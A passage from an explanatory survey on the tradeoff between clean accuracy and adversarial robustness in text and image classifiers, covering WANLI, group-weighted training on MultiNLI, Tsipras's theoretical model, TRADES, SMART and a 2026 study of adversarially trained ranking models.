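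A better main training set can also improve robustness. The T5-11B model that Gupta and colleagues trained on WANLI held up on HANS and two harder versions of SNLI. Its accuracy on WANLI's own test was only 78.3%, while the best models trained on older inference data score above 90% on theirs. These scores come from different tests, so they don't show that robustness lowered accuracy. But Gupta and colleagues judged robustness by the drop from clean to challenge scores, which is easier to keep small when the clean score is only 78.3%.

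Group-weighted training keeps the same data and changes how much each example counts. Sagawa and colleagues' method minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

min over θ of max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. On MultiNLI's six groups, it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Training had to stop early or include a strong penalty on large model weights. Otherwise the model fits nearly every training example in every group, leaving no group with a high loss for the method to reduce.

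The drop in average accuracy looks larger when counted in items. If the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word both times, the model got about 134 more of those 1,148 pairs right, but about 1,700 fewer right across all 123,712 test items. This can be worthwhile if mistakes on the small group do more harm, but someone has to identify the groups in the training data first.

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that combined group weights with FreeLB for a competition on separating an argument's logical form from its content. It reached a ranking score of 57.53, the same as a version that replaced FreeLB with a penalty on inconsistent answers, which needs less compute. The team dropped FreeLB for its larger model because of the extra passes it requires.

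### Why the two goals can conflict

Most of the theory comes from image classification. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues proposed a simple model in which an input has one reliable feature and many weak ones. Suppose the reliable feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time, while each of 100 weak features has a mean of 0.25 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1.

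Averaging the weak features gives the right answer 99.4% of the time, because the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. But if an attacker shifts every feature by 0.5, the weak features point towards the wrong label by 0.25 on average, and accuracy falls to 0.6%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without the attack, since a shift of 0.5 can't turn +1 into −1. Any clean accuracy above 95% must come from the weak features, which the attacker can reverse.

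TRADES, from 2019, starts from a way of splitting the error:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right as written but wrong after some allowed change. Training can weight clean error and boundary error differently, so the designer chooses how much clean accuracy to give up. SMART's smoothness penalty works on the same principle, with much smaller shifts.

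Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, extended the first argument to pretrained models, again for images. They argue that when fine-tuning changes more parameters, a model can reach 99% accuracy with weaker features. They followed 231 models through fine-tuning. On one dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on images in other styles, such as sketches, followed clean accuracy. That matches the surveys of GLUE and SQuAD models, where clean accuracy predicts scores on text from other sources better than it predicts scores on adversarial tests.

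Clean and robust accuracy don't have to conflict. A classifier could in principle be right on every input and every altered version, as long as no allowed change can turn an input of one class into an input of another. Zhu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a model whose output doesn't change under T harmless transformations can have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller than one whose output does. They note that adversarial training can lower the clean accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, but often improves language models.

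That difference may be due more to the size of the perturbations than to the nature of text. SMART shifts each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001 and raises clean accuracy, whereas TextGrad changes up to a quarter of a sentence and lowers clean accuracy by 13 points, much as happens with images.

The theory also fits shortcuts. Word overlap predicts the correct label for 89% of the MNLI pairs where it applies, so a model that learns to ignore it loses accuracy on clean data unless it replaces that clue with a better reading of the grammar.

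Training a model to ignore small changes creates a different problem when a change alters the correct label. If swapping a word for its antonym changes the label, a model that gives both sentences the same answer must be wrong on at least one of them.

### When both scores rise

In the clearest recent case of both scores rising, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (February 2026) trained a BERT-base model to rank passages by relevance to a query. One version was trained against a combination of shifted embeddings, misspelt or rearranged words, gradient-guided word swaps and inserted text. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score in 31.2% of cases with the ordinary model and 10.4% with this version. Average ranking quality on unaltered text rose from 57.0 to 57.7.

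The labels help explain why no scores fell. Adding an unrelated sentence can't make a passage more relevant, and a few typos can't make an irrelevant passage relevant. The training could therefore penalise any resulting rise in the relevance score without teaching the model a wrong answer. This is harder to guarantee for MNLI, where swapping in a synonym may change the correct label.

The protection was narrow, though. Attacks that swap in words that fit the context still succeeded every time, but they needed 44 edits on average instead of 34. Training against embedding shifts alone gave the best ranking quality, 58.1, but attacks that insert sentences remained almost as effective as before, at 28.2%. The same combination of methods raised both kinds of score for a second type of ranking model. For a third type, which judges chatbot replies, clean performance fell from 63.3 to 62.9.

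In the same experiments, loss on unaltered development data fell as adversarial training got stronger, then rose. At the strongest setting, the reply-judging model had a higher clean loss than it did without adversarial training. Clean data can therefore help to choose a strength that doesn't hurt clean performance, but robustness to attacks still has to be tested separately.

Taken together, the experiments suggest different conditions for each outcome:

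- **Both scores rise** when the perturbations are mild or certain to keep their labels and the second test resembles them, or when extra data supply examples that the original training set lacked.
- **Only clean accuracy rises** when the training mainly steadies the model. SMART and FreeLB often do this on small tasks, and gains on tests of altered text are then irregular.
- **Only robust accuracy rises** when the model learns to ignore a change that rarely matters in the standard test, as SAFER did for BERT on synonyms. The price may be a lower score on a different robust test.
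- **Robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls** when the training uses heavy alterations, some of which change the correct answer, or gives extra weight to rare examples that contradict a useful shortcut.
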